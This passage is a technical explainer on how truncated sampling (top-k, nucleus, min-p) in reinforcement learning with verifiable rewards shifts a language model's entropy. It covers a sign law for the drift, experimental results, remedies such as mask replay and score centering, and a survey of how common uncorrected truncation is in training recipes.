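Σ_v q(v) · [π(v)/q(v)] · f(v) = Σ_v π(v) f(v)

as long as the sampler can draw every token to which the policy gives positive probability. A truncated sampler fails this condition, which is also why the KL from policy to sampler is infinite. The weighted sum covers only the kept tokens, and no weight can restore a token that never appears.

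The exact importance ratio is π/(π/Z) = Z for every kept token, so importance weighting only multiplies the drift by Z. In the example, D's logit falls by 0.063 per draw instead of 0.070. With Z = 0.99, importance weighting removes 1% of the drift.

Other weights don't help. If the sampler draws token y with probability q(y) and the trainer gives it weight w(y), the average change in a removed token's logit is proportional to that token's probability under the model times Σ q(y)w(y). This is zero only if the weights average to zero under q. In that case, the kept tokens' logits don't change on average only if every weight is zero.

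Marek and Ryabinin write that importance sampling cancels drift exactly. This is true when the sampler gives every token some probability, as the quantized and outdated samplers in their experiments do, but not under truncation. A trainer may also not apply the factor Z. If the engine returns log-probabilities from before truncation, as vLLM does by default, the computed ratio is 1 rather than Z.

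### The sign law

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, preprint, October 2026) works out how the drift affects the policy's entropy. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers watch entropy closely because a policy with too little stops exploring, while one with too much writes increasingly random text.

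Let H be the policy's entropy at some position, and define

u(v) = π(v) [log π(v) + H]

δ = Σ_v q(v) u(v) − Σ_v π(v) u(v)

Wang and colleagues call δ the sharpness gap. A constant advantage c changes the entropy by −ηcδ on average, apart from terms of order η².

Their theorem gives the sign of δ for two kinds of sampler. A sampler is "sharper" than the policy if the ratio q/π never falls as a token's probability rises, and "flatter" if the ratio never rises. If the policy gives every token some probability and is not uniform, δ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the sampler equals the policy. Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling are sharper because the ratio is 1/Z for the most probable tokens and zero for the rest. Sampling at a temperature below 1 is also sharper. With all these samplers, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises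 it. Temperatures above 1 are flatter and reverse both effects.

The proof for truncation starts by rewriting the gap as

δ = (1 − Z) × (average of u over kept tokens − average of u over removed tokens)

where both averages use the policy's probabilities. The function u is positive only for tokens with a probability above e^(−H), which is 0.28 in the five-token example, so only A qualifies. With k = 3 the kept set includes A, and both removed tokens have negative values. The two averages are 0.136 and −0.088, which gives δ = 0.022. The update described earlier indeed lowers the entropy from 1.269 to 1.247 nats when c = 1, and raises it to 1.291 when c = −1. If truncation is so strict that it also removes tokens with positive u, the kept tokens still have the higher average, because u increases with probability in that range. Wang and colleagues extend the result to other sharper samplers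 by writing each one as a mixture of truncations.

The theorem assumes that the kept tokens are the most probable ones, but locally typical sampling can violate this assumption. If it kept only B, the gap would be −0.14, and a positive constant would raise the entropy.

### Why centred rewards still drift

Most current algorithms subtract the group's average reward, so the advantages in each group add up to zero. A constant can still remain and cause drift, because many trainers weight every token equally, which makes a long response count for more than a short one.

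Suppose a group has one correct response of 100 tokens and one failed response of 300 tokens. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but the average over tokens is (50 − 150)/400 = −0.25. Wang and colleagues call this average the net advantage, N. Failed responses are often longer, which makes N negative, and under truncation a negative N raises entropy.

How developers treat responses that hit the length limit can reverse the sign of N. Some count them as failures. Others include them as zeros in the group's average reward but exclude them from the update. If the 300-token response had hit the limit, excluding it would leave only the correct response in the update, and N would be +0.5.

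Setting N to zero doesn't remove all of the drift. Marek and Ryabinin point out that advantages can average zero over a group without averaging zero after each prefix. The policy moves toward the sampler after prefixes with a positive expected advantage, such as those that usually lead to a correct answer, and away from it after prefixes with a negative one, such as those that already contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that failed responses contained more positions where the model was unsure and the sharpness gap was large. In their runs, failures therefore raised entropy more than successes lowered it, even when N was zero.

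### Entropy in short runs

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 15 steps. The sampler applied top-k with k = 20 and then top-p with a threshold of 0.95. These are the average changes in entropy, in thousandths of a nat per step:

| Treatment of over-length responses | Truncated rollouts | Pure sampling | Truncated rollouts, renormalized trainer |
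|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out of the update (N = +0.30) | −9.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Count as failures, then set N to 0 | +2.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Count as failures (N = −0.08) | +11.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Under truncation, entropy moved in the direction the sign law predicts. The middle row also shows the small rise in entropy that remains when N is zero. The three treatments gave nearly the same result with pure sampling, and also when the trainer divided its probabilities by their total over the kept set, as the sampler does. Truncation therefore made the treatments differ only because the trainer's probabilities did not account for it.

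With exact importance ratios, 98% of the difference between the first and last rows remained. This fits the theory closely, since the average retained mass was 0.99. When the trainer made four clipped updates on each batch, as PPO often does, the difference per batch was about seven times as large.

When truncation retains 0.99 of the probability mass, the sampler-to-policy KL is only about 0.01 nats per token, which would look negligible in a training log. Milder truncation, using nucleus sampling at 0.99 without top-k, still produced 28% of the difference. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, where the sampler is flatter than the policy, the effects reversed in all three repetitions.

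The size of the effect is harder to predict than its sign. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from another model family, had a similar calculated drift, but its entropy changed only about an eighth as much. The theory covers small steps in a policy with separate logits at every position, whereas real networks share weights between positions and are trained with optimizers that rescale the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that one such optimizer, Adam, made the change in entropy level off when the drift was large.

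### Accuracy after ten steps

The accuracy experiment used MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. All runs continued from step 20 of an earlier run that had used truncated rollouts without a correction. Over-length responses counted as failures, and long correct answers received a lower reward. The table gives averages over four repetitions after ten more steps, with accuracy measured on 300 problems held out from training:

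| Training method | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated rollouts, no correction | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated rollouts, N set to 0 | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated rollouts, renormalized trainer | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Pure sampling | 84.0% | +0.007 |

The model scored 78.7% before training, so uncorrected training made it worse. Renormalizing the trainer led to a score 8.8 points higher than no correction (computed before rounding), with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.1. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model scored 50.0% with renormalization and 36.9% without correction.

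These figures probably overstate the benefit for a run that uses the correction from the beginning. Wang and colleagues note that part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 uncorrected steps before the comparison. They also evaluated the starting model only once, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the measured gain over the starting model, because every run began from the same weights.

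### Runaway entropy over 100 steps

Drift can reinforce itself when the advantage is negative. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with k equally likely tokens in the kept set and many more equally likely tokens outside it. Under a constant advantage c, the lost mass x changes at a rate proportional to −c x²(1 − x). If c is negative, the lost mass grows, and a rise from 3% to 6% makes it grow almost four times as fast. The lost mass shrinks when c is positive, but more slowly as it gets smaller.

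The 100-step runs on the 2B model followed this pattern. Entropy started at 0.30 nats and held-out accuracy at about 46%. "Failures" means that over-length responses counted as failures:

| Training method | Final entropy, nats | Accuracy at step 50 | Accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, no correction | 4.4–5.5 | 0% | stopped at step 50 |
| Failures, N set to 0 | 4.5–6.5 | 23.0% | 22.2% |
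| Over-length responses left out | 0.07 | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Failures, renormalized trainer | 0.21–0.26 | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Failures, baseline weighted by sharpness gap | 0.20–0.29 | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Failures, N set to 0, pure sampling | 0.22–0.26 | 65.7% | 69.7% |

Setting N to zero worked well over ten steps with a 9B model, but over 100 steps with a 2B model it only delayed the rise in entropy by 17 or 18 steps. The small drift it leaves behind eventually raised entropy. The fifth method chooses each group's baseline so that the calculated effects of the drift on entropy cancel. This kept entropy low without changing how the trainer computes probabilities.

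Leaving out over-length responses reduced entropy to 0.07 nats, but accuracy held up fairly well. Truncation therefore doesn't always make a run fail, and a developer whose settings happen to produce a positive N might not notice a problem within 100 steps.

The truncation rule also matters. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 limits the lost probability mass to 5%, while top-k has no comparable limit. With N set to zero, entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats and then fell under nucleus sampling alone, but it peaked at 4.5 to 7.3 nats when the sampler also used top-k. Wang and colleagues caution that the 5% limit doesn't by itself explain the fall.

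All of these runs used mathematics problems, with two or three repetitions per method, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. Contributors to Hugging Face's TRL library trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, once per setting. According to Wang and colleagues, entropy over the last 20 steps was 3.63 with truncation, 0.69 with a top-p threshold of 1.0, and 0.54 with truncation and a renormalized trainer. The run with entropy of 3.63 already used importance ratios computed against the truncated distribution.

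### Sampling without truncation

The simplest remedy is to turn off top-k and nucleus sampling for the rollouts. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this in asynchronous training, where rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. Its method relies on importance ratios, which require every token to have positive probability, and the full softmax ensures this.

Pure sampling can put very unlikely tokens in the rollouts. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, truncation helps training by keeping such tokens from becoming optimization targets. A nonsense token in an otherwise correct response would receive the same positive advantage as the rest of the response. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of this problem, since pure sampling did about as well as the best corrected methods. But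 those runs lasted at most 100 steps, and the problem could be worse for models with a less reliable tail.

### Mask replay

Mask replay keeps the truncation and makes the trainer use it too. The engine records the kept set at every position, and the trainer computes each token's log-probability within that set:

log π_S(y) = log π(y) − log π(S)

where π(S) is the current policy's total probability on the recorded set. *DeepSeek-V3.2* introduces the technique under the name Keep Sampling Mask. If the weights have changed since the engine wrote the rollouts, the old and new policies still cover the same tokens, so importance ratios between them can correct for that change. The developers report that nucleus sampling with mask replay "effectively preserves language consistency" during training, but they give no figures for this effect. Wang and colleagues list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's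 MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 as other systems that replay the mask.

Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) had earlier trained a policy within a restricted vocabulary in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to teach a model to ask questions about images without first showing it examples. At each step, a separate language model chose the permitted words using top-k, nucleus or a probability floor, and the policy was a softmax over those words. In a test with an 86-word vocabulary, the reward depended on whether another model's answer to the question matched a given answer. The success rate was 0.17 without truncation and 0.48 when a language model trained on related texts chose the words. However, the questions for any one image were almost identical.

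That language model stayed fixed, so the policy couldn't alter its own kept set. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) took the permitted words from the nucleus of a periodically updated copy of the policy. In current systems, the kept set comes from the policy that generated the rollouts, so the engine has to pass it to the trainer.

Storing the kept sets takes little memory when k is small. With k = 20, the token IDs for a batch of 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each take up less than 3 gigabytes. Nucleus sampling can keep many more tokens at positions where the distribution is flat. Wang and colleagues avoided storage by having the trainer recompute the kept set from its own logits. Because of small numerical differences between the engine and the trainer, the sampled token fell outside the recomputed set about 0.06% of the time, so they added it back.

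### What happens to the removed tokens

Under mask replay, drawing token y changes the logits by

Δz = ηA(e_y − q)

Since q is zero outside the kept set, the logits of removed tokens don't change. Their probabilities still can, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. If the sampler with k = 3 draws A with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, D's probability under the full policy falls from 0.070 to 0.059. If it draws C instead, D's probability rises to 0.076. In a real network, tokens also share weights, so updates to the kept tokens shift the logits of the removed ones.

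Mask replay stops the systematic push on removed tokens, but it provides no reward information about whether those tokens are good or bad. A removed token can return if a kept token's logit falls far enough relative to its own. For example, if responses containing C keep failing, C's logit falls. Once it has dropped by 0.76 relative to D's, D replaces C in the top three and the sampler can start to draw it. A useful token far down the ranking has little chance of returning this way. If a correct answer requires that token, the policy may never find the answer.

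The method trains the truncated policy, so it makes most sense when the deployed model uses the same truncation. If a developer trained the example policy with k = 3 and then deployed it without truncation, the model could sample D and E, which training had never evaluated.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift by subtraction. From the gradient ∇log π(y) of the sampled token, which statisticians call the score, they subtract its average under the sampler:

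∇log π(y) − Σ_v q(v) ∇log π(v)

The result averages to zero over the sampler's draws, so a constant reward no longer changes the policy on average. For truncation, this update is the same as mask replay, because the subtracted average equals ∇log π(S), as derived earlier, and the gradient of log π_S(y) is ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(S). Wang and colleagues implemented both and found the gradients differed by about three parts in a million, which is rounding error.

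Score centering can also correct for mismatches other than truncation. Engines often quantize the model, storing its numbers with less precision to save time and memory. In Marek and Ryabinin's harshest test, on a 30-billion-parameter model with a heavily quantized sampler, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, capped importance ratios reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. With mild quantization, even uncorrected training was stable. Marek and Ryabinin didn't test truncation, and they deliberately made the mismatch severe so that differences would appear within short runs. When the rollouts came from much older weights, score centering worked best combined with importance ratios, because alone it still measures the link between tokens and rewards under the old sampler.

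Computing the exact average requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that storing these for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 152,000, would take 20 terabytes. They store only the 128 highest log-probabilities at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's own distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With this method, training time was within 1% of the usual.

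Those stored log-probabilities must be computed after truncation. If the engine returned raw log-probabilities, and nothing else differed between engine and trainer, the correction would be zero. With post-truncation values and at most 128 kept tokens, the method is exact, since no probability is left for the tail. If a nucleus contains more than 128 tokens, the approximation assigns some probability to removed tokens and leaves part of the drift uncorrected.

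### How common uncorrected truncation is

Wang and colleagues surveyed technical reports, papers and public recipes for this kind of training. Of the 105 in their main count, 50 didn't disclose the sampler. Among the other 55, 46 sampled without truncation and used the same temperature in the sampler and trainer, and 2 used truncation with a correction. The remaining 7, or 13% of those 55, had an uncorrected mismatch between sampler and trainer, caused by truncation in 5 cases and temperature in 2. Most reports on large models were among the 50 that didn't disclose the sampler, so the 13% is weak evidence about commercial training.

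They also read the source code of 19 trainers. Most turn truncation off by default, but ROLL uses a top-p threshold of 0.7 and k = 50 without correcting for the truncation. Megatron-LM's trainer doesn't set k, so a Qwen3 model's configuration file can turn on top-k sampling with k = 20 without the developer asking for it. Several projects added safeguards during 2026. TRL's asynchronous trainer now replays the mask automatically, verl offers optional score centering (off by default), and torchtitan rejects any top-p threshold below 1.
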